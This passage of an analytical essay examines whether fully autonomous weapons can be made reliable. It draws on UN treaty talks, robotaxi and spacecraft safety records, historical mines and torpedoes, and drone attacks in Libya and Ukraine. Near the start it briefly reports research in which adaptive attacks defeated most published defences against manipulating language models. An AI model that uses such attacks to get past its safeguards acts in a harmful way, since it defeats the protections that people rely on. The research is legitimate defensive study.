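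For some programs, engineers can prove that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of a particular picture will alter the program's answer. This proof helps against subtle tampering, but it doesn't cover larger changes, such as those a cardboard box makes to the picture.

Work on language models suggests that published tests often overstate how well defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating these models. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The difference arose largely because the original tests used fixed attacks, while a real opponent changes tactics after failing.

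OpenAI researchers found in January 2025 that many attacks on its reasoning models failed more often when the models had more time to work on a problem, although some attacks still succeeded. A loitering drone may have time for a second look, but a missile defence system usually does not. Both studies covered language models, so their success rates do not apply to the smaller vision programs in most weapons. They do show, for those programs too, that a defence has not been seriously tested if it has beaten only old attacks.

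People are also easy to deceive. Armies have used dummy tanks for generations, and Serbian decoys fooled NATO pilots in 1999. But a pilot who realises a target was a dummy can warn other pilots during the same operation, while a fully autonomous weapon out of contact with its base cannot warn other weapons.

### Captured weapons and repeated attempts

An enemy who captures a weapon can study it in a laboratory instead of guessing from a distance. Captures are common in wars with many drones. For example, Ukrainian intelligence published a list of components from Russia's V2U drone that included an American-designed Nvidia computing module.

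Testing tells users how often a weapon fails when nobody is looking for its failures. Suppose that a wrong attack occurs in only one in a million simulated scenes. Users who run 30,000 trials have about a 3% chance of seeing it:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^30,000 ≈ 3%.

If a weapon's software fails in one in a million scenes, an enemy who copies it and runs 3 million simulated scenes has about a 95% chance of finding a failure. The enemy can then try to recreate that scene on the battlefield. The weapon's failure rate would no longer be one in a million, because it would depend on how often the enemy succeeds.

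The users can run the same search for flaws, and they can start earlier because they have the weapon before anyone captures it. They may also have the original training data and a better simulator. But finding a flaw does not fix it, and the users have to deal with every serious flaw, while the enemy needs only one. Designers can make a weapon erase its software if it crashes, but this will not work if the crash breaks the erasing device.

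Even without a captured copy, an enemy can learn by trial and error. If each new disguise has an independent 5% chance of fooling the weapon, the chance that at least one of 60 disguises works is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

Sixty painted sheets or plywood models would cost far less than one armoured vehicle. The enemy also has to see how the weapon reacts, and learns less from a weapon that attacks only once than from one that circles and attacks repeatedly.

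Users can respond by putting different recognition programs in different weapons, but each program needs its own evidence of reliability. If one program needs 30,000 trials without a failure, four need 120,000. The programs may also share a weakness, as happened in Go, where an attack developed against one program also worked against others.

Frequent software changes give an enemy less time to exploit each version, but they also leave less time to test it. Varying a drone's route requires much less testing, because the designers can test the limits on the route once and let it change within them.

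### When two secret systems meet

Each side might understand its own weapons well and still be unable to predict what will happen when they meet the other side's. Scharre points out that competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms. In the Flash Crash, trading programs reacted to one another in ways their owners had not expected.

A simpler case occurred on Amazon in 2011. Two booksellers were using automatic pricing for a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each full round therefore multiplied the prices by

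0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.27.

At that rate the price doubled about every three rounds, and it reached more than $23 million before somebody noticed. Both rules were simple, and each seller could predict exactly what their own program would do with any price. Neither knew the other's rule, so neither could see that the two together would keep raising the price.

Weapons could escalate in the same way. Suppose drones on one side of a border answer each shot with one shot, and drones on the other side answer with two. After a single mistaken shot, the number of shots doubles with every exchange, and the tenth exchange would involve hundreds. The drones would soon run out of ammunition, but by then they might have started a war. A limit on the total number of shots would help, and either side could adopt one without knowing how the other's software works.

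The danger also means that users sometimes want to be predictable. A government that wants to avoid war may benefit if its rival knows where its drones will not go and what they will never attack. The United States and the Soviet Union followed similar reasoning in 1972, when they agreed on rules for how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. Horowitz and Scharre have suggested a comparable agreement for autonomous systems. Such rules could reveal a weapon's limits while keeping its routes and codes secret, though an enemy in wartime could use the published limits to find safe places.

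### What the UN talks decided about predictability

The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A drone that flies a random route inside narrow limits could pass this test, because its users know what it might hit. A weapon that changed its own definition of a target during a mission probably could not.

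Governments discussed similar rules in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the convention's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects. It also recommended that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission settings without human involvement, including through learning in real time. This fits the approach of fixing a weapon's limits and allowing it freedom within them.

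That draft did not explicitly require predictability. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for the wording to be restored, and a draft published in July 2026 included it. In August the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep both the prohibition and a requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

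The Red Cross also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. A weapon programmed to target that bus could strike it after it had returned to civilian use and was no longer a lawful target. The restriction would make a weapon's effects easier to predict, though an enemy could still try to disguise a civilian object as a tank.

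Delegations disagreed about the predictability requirement on 2 September. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows four main positions:

- Russia objected that the terms were unclear and offered to work on definitions.
- The United States had serious concerns about the paragraph and proposed testing weapons' reliability instead, with a link to the existing laws of war.
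- Türkiye argued that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns. It wanted the draft to require weapons to be "adequately" predictable.
- Pakistan argued that people cannot judge a weapon's likely effects unless they can anticipate its behaviour.

A United Nations transcript from later that day shows that Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Ukraine, which was fighting a war involving many drones, said the requirement was common sense because any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon.

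Türkiye was right that an absolute standard would be unworkable. Read literally, a rule that a weapon must operate predictably might even forbid a random patrol route. But a qualifier would have solved that problem without removing the requirement. Pakistan's argument is also hard to dismiss, because commanders who have to limit a weapon's effects need to know roughly what it will do.

The chairman kept the disputed paragraph in the next day's draft and added an explanation of the terms, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning. In the afternoon, Chile complained that explainability no longer had the same status as predictability, reliability and traceability, according to another United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text removed references to all four terms, and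 names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened it.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chairman later explained that the report's safety measures rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This keeps part of the purpose of the predictability requirement, because a user who understands a weapon's effects must be able to predict them to some extent. But a government can now accept the text without accepting an explicit test of predictability or reliability. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated its understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

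The review conference agreed in November to a two-year process in which experts still have to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single government can block a predictability rule.

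Even a rule with the word "adequately" would leave governments to decide how much predictability is enough. They would also have to decide whether a weapon must be predictable only under ordinary test conditions or also when an enemy has studied it and is trying to deceive it.

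## What civilian machines that run without people on board show

Some civilian machines now run with nobody on board and have few accidents. Robotaxis carry passengers through city traffic, driverless metros run with no staff on the train, and space probes operate billions of miles from Earth. These examples bear on Scharre's argument, which rests partly on the claim that no machine has ever been highly reliable without people present. How far they apply to weapons depends on who can still help each machine, how quickly, and what the machine does when its software cannot handle a situation.

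### Robotaxi crash rates

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the most detailed crash data. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Its figures imply roughly the following:

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
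|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Only three crashes caused serious injury or death, so chance could have affected the result. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in these crashes is about 85% to 99%, and for all injury crashes it is about 79% to 85%. Deaths are too rare to tell, even over this mileage, whether the death rate alone is lower.

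The company made this comparison itself, but similar ones have passed peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and a later one over 56.7 million miles that found the largest reduction at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found that injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers.

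The human figures are less certain than Waymo's because people don't report every crash. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and raises the human figure to allow for this. Without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the cars have had some of their worst problems.

These results are strong evidence that a machine with no one on board can do a dangerous job more safely than people can. Accidents still happen regularly. The cars had an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, including crashes that other drivers caused. The fleet was driving four million miles a week in early 2026, so that rate amounts to two or three injury crashes a week.

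### What remote staff do

People still help the cars from a distance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They answer questions that the software sends when it cannot decide what to do, and the software can reject their answers. They do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds each way from American centres and 0.25 seconds from those abroad.

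Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides, so remote staff cannot be doing most of the driving. They are also too slow to prevent many crashes. In January 2026 a child ran out from behind a double-parked car in Santa Monica, too suddenly for remote staff to have slowed the robotaxi before it hit the child. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* relays Waymo's account that the robotaxi itself braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact.

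A short answer from remote staff at the right moment could prevent a crash, so the crash record reflects both the cars and the staff. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes. Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven American companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Remote staff can also cause mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information, although the companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

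### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, though, the software also sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had added this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

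Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began arriving much faster than usual, answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops, and in more than 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's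 hotline 31 times and that emergency workers once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the delays during the power cut looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Seventy people can look after thousands of cars as long as the cars need help at different times. The power cut made many cars need help at once, so the remote staff became a common-mode failure, holding up cars that were mostly able to cross the intersections without them.

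Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars less dependent on people. It can now tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power, so the cars do not have to send a request about each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This supports the view that machines sometimes work better when they decide without people. However, people recognised that hundreds of separate requests came from one event, called the cars in and changed the software. They were slow, but a fully autonomous weapon would have nobody to do this until it returned.

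### Faults that affect a whole fleet

Losing the connection can be worse than overloading it. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. Some were on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries (Caixin Global, 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the cars stopped wherever they were because they lost their link to Baidu's cloud computers. According to the same commentary, a draft national standard would require cars to handle such a loss safely by themselves.

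A fail-safe can also cause harm if the software misreads the accident. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a San Francisco robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, for which pulling over is a sensible fail-safe, so the robotaxi pulled over to get out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

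Waymo's recalls show how one flaw can affect every copy of a machine. In April 2026 an empty car slowed down for a flooded road but did not stop. The resulting recall covered 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo sent every car an interim update on the day of the incident. A shared fault is more dangerous, but it is also easier to remove if the operator can reach the machines.

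The problem of cars entering closed freeway lanes has been harder to fix. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into closed construction zones. From 1 October, cars entered closed lanes another 11 times. Three of these incidents were on 9 November, three days after the company tightened its operating limits to keep cars away from closures (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of them (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company reported no collisions or injuries from cars entering closed lanes.

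These failures matter because operating limits are central to the case for building reliability into weapons before launch. Waymo had good maps, constant contact with its cars and a strong reason to avoid another recall, yet its new limits failed within days. A limit drawn on a map does not help much against a hazard that has just appeared, such as a row of cones that someone put out an hour ago.

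### Driverless metros

Metros avoid most of these surprises by keeping other traffic and nearly all people off the track. In 2023, unattended trains ran on 1,686 km of metro line, or 9% of the world's total, according to Rollingstock World. Most of these lines have platform screen doors, which open only when a train is in the station. UITP (2021), the international public transport association, describes more than 35 years of safe and reliable service, but it is a trade body and gives no accident rate.

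*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), published by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sets out how trains without staff on board should work. A train must not leave a platform until the system receives confirmation that the doors are locked, no alarm is active and the track ahead is clear. If the system detects an obstacle as the train leaves, the train brakes automatically and an alarm sounds in the control room. No other train can enter the platform until an authorised person has identified the cause, recorded it and reset the system. Technical systems handle nearly everything in normal service, but control room staff can help in emergencies.

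Requiring a positive signal before a train moves is safer than letting it move whenever there is no alarm, because the train then stays still if a sensor fails. But the signal has to come from the equipment whose state it reports. On 1 June 2019, an automated train in Yokohama, Japan, received an order to change direction at the end of the line and confirmed that it had done so. It then ran backwards for about 25 metres into a buffer, injuring 14 people, six of them seriously (The Japan Times, 2019). A broken wire had kept the order from reaching the motors, and the confirmation did not come from the motors. The light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island also did not come from the equipment it was meant to report on.

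Three people in the Yokohama control room were monitoring the train, but none of them noticed it reversing until it made an emergency stop, according to SoraNews24 (2019). They therefore provided little protection during the 25 metres it travelled. People were more useful in restoring service, which Japan Today reports resumed three days later with drivers at the controls while the company looked for the cause.

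Screen doors also leave some danger, and in January 2022 a driverless train in Shanghai killed a passenger who had become trapped at one. A metro still has far fewer ways to fail than a car in a city, because its builders chose what would be on the track. The CAPTOR mine's designers similarly chose its depth, but few weapons can operate in an environment that simple.

### How a space probe protects itself

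Help reaches a deep-space probe very slowly. In 2023 a radio signal took about 18.5 hours to reach Voyager 2, so engineers had to wait 37 hours to learn whether a command had worked. They therefore program probes to survive a fault until people can diagnose it. The details differ between missions, but this fault protection usually works as follows:

1. The computer keeps comparing temperatures, voltages, the direction the craft is pointing and other readings with preset limits. A separate timer restarts the computer if it stops responding.
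2. If a reading is outside its limits several times in a row, the software treats it as a real fault and not a momentary error.
3. The software tries a local repair, such as restarting a device or switching to a spare.
4. If that fails, or the fault is serious, the craft enters safe mode. It abandons its planned activities, turns off instruments it can do without, and points its solar panels (if it has any) at the Sun and its antenna at Earth. Then it sends a simple signal and waits.
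5. If no command arrives for a set number of days, the software assumes that the radio may be at fault and tries spare receivers and antennas.
6. Engineers on Earth study the data, usually test a repair on a copy of the craft's computer, and send commands to bring it back to normal step by step.

NASA's New Horizons spacecraft lost contact with Earth on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded because it was compressing old data while storing the commands for the flyby. The craft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and contacted Earth about 80 minutes after going silent. Signals took nine hours to travel to the craft and back, but engineers had it working normally again by 7 July, and the flyby succeeded.

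Fault protection can also correct operators' mistakes. In July 2023 engineers accidentally sent Voyager 2 a command that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. They restored contact two weeks later with an unusually powerful signal. If that had not worked, the craft would have re-aimed its antenna by itself in October, as it does several times a year.

A spacecraft's safe mode can contribute to its loss. In 2006 NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor after ten years of service. Five months earlier, engineers had sent it an update that wrote data to the wrong place in its memory. This eventually jammed a solar panel, and the craft went into safe mode and turned one of its batteries towards the Sun. The battery overheated, and the craft ran out of power. The loss fits Perrow's account of accidents in which several failures interact in ways that operators did not expect.

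Sometimes a space probe cannot stop and wait for instructions when something fails. In 2004, Cassini had to fire its engine for about 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn, and the signal that the burn had begun took 84 minutes to reach Earth. If Cassini had gone into safe mode during the burn, it would have flown past the planet, so its designers programmed it to restart the burn on a spare engine if the first one failed.

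Mars landers also have to land without human control, because the descent takes about seven minutes and a signal to Earth can take more than 20. NASA has sent ten landers, and nine landed successfully. The other, Mars Polar Lander, crashed in 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as contact with the ground and shut off the engines about 40 metres up.

Nine successes in ten attempts is a remarkable record for landing on another planet, but one failure in ten is not a very low failure rate. These landings are also the closest civilian match to a weapon that nobody can help, because during the few minutes of descent the craft can rely only on what its engineers built into it. But those engineers had spent years preparing for one descent at a known place and time, and nobody was trying to stop it.

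### How the machines compare with a weapon

| Machine | Can anyone intervene? | Is there an enemy? | Is stopping safe? | Can engineers test it in real conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Yes, usually within seconds or minutes if the link works and staff are free | Rarely, apart from vandals and protesters | Usually, but it can block traffic or trap passengers | Yes, on the same streets |
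| Driverless metro | Yes, from the control room | Rarely | Usually, but not always in a fire | Yes, on the same track |
| Deep-space probe | Yes, after minutes to days, but not during a landing | No | Usually, but not while landing or entering orbit | Partly, in test chambers and simulators |
| Fully autonomous weapon | No | Yes | Usually when attacking, but often not when defending | Only partly before a war |

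In some respects, weapons have an easier task than the civilian machines in the table. A drone that holds fire does not block an ambulance or strand a passenger. A weapon also needs to work for only a few hours, while Voyager 2 has been running since 1977.

But choosing targets is harder than avoiding collisions. A robotaxi can brake for almost anything solid in its path without working out whether a bus is carrying soldiers or schoolchildren. A metro train only has to detect that something is on the track. A weapon has to hit some objects and spare others that may look the same, so good results in avoiding collisions do not show that a machine can choose targets.

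These machines show that some dangerous technology can be safe without people on board. Scharre's claim concerns fully autonomous weapons, which must also operate without remote staff, a control room or an engineer who can respond the next day. None of the civilian machines has kept serious failures very rare over many uses under those conditions, let alone while an enemy was trying to make it fail.

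Robotaxis have faced mild hostile interference. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could disable one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone. Its designers wanted it to respond this cautiously when something strange blocked its sensors, and nobody was hurt. If an enemy found an equally easy way to make a weapon hold fire, that would also hurt nobody at first, but the weapon's users would soon want to make it less cautious.

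## What weapons already used without human supervision show

For more than a century, navies have used weapons that had to work without human help while an enemy tried to defeat them. Drones that pick their own targets are much newer, and most public evidence about them comes from a few reports on the wars in Ukraine and Libya.

### Sea mines

An old-fashioned contact mine explodes when any ship hits it, whether a destroyer or a ferry, so its safety depends entirely on where it is and how long it stays dangerous. A treaty signed at The Hague in 1907 requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

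Limits on where a weapon operates don't always hold. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Turkish divers neutralised a naval mine that had drifted close to the Bosporus, hundreds of miles from the fighting. Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for the mine.

By August 1972, American aircraft had dropped thousands of magnetic mines off North Vietnam, which exploded when they sensed the disturbance that a steel ship makes in the Earth's magnetic field. On 4 August, a solar storm disturbed the field, and aircrews saw about two dozen mines explode within roughly half a minute with no ships near them. Delores Knipp and colleagues, who reconstructed the episode in 2018 from declassified Navy records, report that the Navy thought the storm was the likely cause.

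This was a common-mode failure. Every mine had the same kind of sensor, and one event unrelated to ships set off many of them at once. Ships already had reason to avoid the water where the mines were laid, so restricting the mines to that area limited the effects of a fault that nobody had designed for.

### Torpedoes that turned back

The US Navy's first homing torpedo, nicknamed Fido, entered combat in May 1943. It detected the noise of a German U-boat through underwater microphones and steered towards it. Aircrews dropped it on U-boats they had already found, which makes it semi-autonomous by today's definitions, but nobody could call it back. It travelled at about 12 knots, too slowly to catch most warships, so friendly ships had some protection even though the torpedo could not distinguish them from enemy ships.

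By the usual count, aircrews dropped 204 of these torpedoes on submarines and sank 37, or 18%. The torpedo was so slow that a U-boat that knew about it could have escaped on the surface, so the Navy kept it secret and called it a mine. Germany's own homing torpedo lost its surprise within weeks of its first major use, when Allied escorts started towing noisemakers to draw it away.

A torpedo that homes in on noise can also home in on the submarine that fired it, so German crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing. Historians suspect that at least one U-boat was sunk by its own torpedo, but nobody survived to confirm it.

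The best-documented cases of torpedoes hitting the submarine that fired them involve torpedoes without homing systems. In October 1944 the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship. The torpedo circled back and hit the Tang near the stern, killing 78 men. Nine survived, including the captain, who had watched it coming. USS Tullibee was probably sunk the same way in March 1944, leaving one survivor.

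American submarines fired about 14,700 torpedoes during the war, so two sinkings are about one per 7,000 shots. Torpedoes circled back more often than that, but some missed the submarine that fired them.

Engineers later fitted torpedoes with a device that shuts them down if they turn too far back towards the submarine. Like the F-16's ground-avoidance device, it works because it relies on something easy to measure, in this case the torpedo's own heading. It would not stop a torpedo that was chasing the wrong ship.

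### Weapons that search for a target

Searching makes mistakes more likely, because the weapon has to choose among whatever it finds. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy introduced in the early 1980s, flew to where a crew thought an enemy ship was. If it found nothing, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. For a half-hour flight and a ship moving at 30 knots, that area is a circle 15 nautical miles in radius:

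π × 15² ≈ 700 square nautical miles.

Doubling the flight time would quadruple the area, and any merchant ship inside it could come into the missile's view.

Israel's Harpy drone attacks only things that emit a certain kind of radar signal, but its long flight gives it many chances to find the wrong one. An enemy can hide from it by switching off the radar. The Harpy has been in service since the 1990s, but that is weak evidence of reliability without a public count of its combat launches and what they hit.

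Missiles that home in on radar can hit the wrong target. In April 1999, a NATO aircraft fired a HARM missile at a Yugoslav radar, but the missile flew into Bulgaria and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, without killing anyone.

Robert Work argues that American weapons with autonomous functions have proved effective, reliable and safe over eight decades of combat. This is the best case for treating the older weapons as a precedent, but it rests mostly on weapons whose targets a person had picked. For example, US forces used the CBU-105 bomb in Iraq in 2003. It released 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles that someone had selected, and each munition found its own vehicle within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet.

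The American weapons that searched for their own targets without human supervision have almost no combat record. Work notes that the Navy never used the Tomahawk version in combat and that the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. The CAPTOR mine was meant for a war with the Soviet Union that never happened. The Pentagon kept these weapons safe largely by hardly using them, which was cautious but leaves their reliability in war unknown.

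### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described a 2020 attack on retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and news reports around the world soon described the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

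The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating autonomously, and its wording left open whether the drones had used their autonomous mode or merely had one. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to order each attack. Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was there, but it may not show which mode the drone used. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom notes that nobody has confirmed a death from autonomous use.

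The case is evidence that a weapon with this ability reached a battlefield. We can't estimate even a rough failure rate from it, because no outsider knows how many drones flew in autonomous mode, if any did.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms that the test happened about two years before that report. Many retellings leave out the delay, which makes the change in Ukraine look more sudden than it was.

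The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, speaking at a press event that Ukraine's embassy organised. According to Glavcom's summary of the article, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a setting called "Terminator" and searched a defined stretch of the front. They were to destroy whatever their software recognised as a target. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

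There is no recording of the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the story and probably won't, because Ukraine's official position requires a person to be involved in the final decision. Kokhanovskyy also works in the industry that would sell such drones. But his account is specific, and he gave it in public at an event his government had arranged, so there is no particular reason to dismiss it.

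Even if every detail is true, the test provides little evidence about reliability. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would destroy everything they found in the area. If users regard everything there as a target, almost no attack can count as wrong. The users made the important judgement before launch, when they decided that nobody in the area needed sparing. That judgement would have been wrong if a soldier was surrendering or a civilian had stayed behind, and the later flight might not have revealed the mistake.

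The sample is also tiny. Suppose that all ten drones attacked only proper targets and that each counts as an independent trial. The highest failure rate that would still give ten clean results 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Since the ten flew together over the same ground with the same software, even this is generous.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that one of the drones had been fully autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators:

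- The drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals.
- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- They carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer was not encrypted. Investigators found pictures of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

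Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show wreckage of the one that killed the three people. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the recovered parts. Nearly everything else comes from one side in the war. Still, it is hard to explain why a piloted drone would have no antennas, and the evidence is much better than any published about Libya.

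Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites experts who said these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But according to both Meduza and The Insider, operators had sent the drone to a particular gas station, and the software chose only what to hit there, such as a propane tank. The drone might therefore count as semi-autonomous under US policy, unless it could also have chosen another target on the way, but in either case nobody could have stopped it in flight.

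The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the gas station and exploded before reaching its target. This was a navigation failure, and no one has reported that the recognition software mistook one object for another. The operators meant to attack a place where civilians buy fuel, so it isn't clear that the deaths were an unintended engagement. A more reliable drone might have hit the propane tanks and killed more people.

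### How common such weapons are

Sources disagree about whether these two cases are exceptions. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites a report by the think tank CSIS, which found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Russia's V2U drone has no parts for operator control and chooses targets independently. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Russia used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May.

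The reports probably disagree partly because they cover different armies and define autonomy differently. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* calls Ukraine's Saker Scout drone autonomous because it can find and strike 47 types of military equipment, as well as infantry. But an operator may still approve each strike by such a drone.

### Hit rates and wrong targets

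CSIS estimates that AI guidance raises drone hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. According to The Decoder, a unit that once needed eight or nine drones per target often needs only one or two with AI guidance, and a guidance module costs $50 to $100.

A hit rate measures how often a drone strikes the object it was aiming at. The rate of wrong targets measures how often that object was something nobody meant to attack. The first can improve enormously while the second stays the same. Suppose that 5 drones in every 100 aim at the wrong object:

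| Per 100 drones launched | 15% hit rate | 75% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right objects hit | 14 | 71 |
| Wrong objects hit | Fewer than 1 | About 4 |
| Share of hits that are wrong | 5% | 5% |

Better guidance makes each drone five times as likely to hit the object it selects, whether or not that object is the right target. The share of hits that are wrong does not change. An army that used the improvement to launch fewer drones would do no extra harm, but one that launched the same number would hit five times as many wrong objects.

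The CSIS figures that The Decoder reports include hit rates for attack drones, but not how often they hit the wrong target. The figures also include a 1.6% false-alarm rate for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for incoming drones. False alarms are fairly easy to measure because someone soon finds out whether a drone was really coming. But when an attack drone without a communications link destroys a vehicle, there may be nobody to check whose vehicle it was.

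One incident may have involved a wrong target of this kind. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the *Financial Times* that the Latvian military was considering another theory, that jamming had disoriented the drones and they had then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the seeker may have correctly identified an oil facility, but in the wrong country. A limit on where the drones could strike should have prevented this, but the jamming that sends a drone off course can also defeat such a limit.

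### Why armies cut the link

Jamming is the most direct reason for armies to do without an operator. A piloted drone that loses its radio signal usually misses or crashes. Jamming can also block satellite navigation. According to Gwara Media, Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises Ukraine's president, predicts that jamming will eventually cover all of Russia and that long-range drones will have to navigate and find targets by other means.

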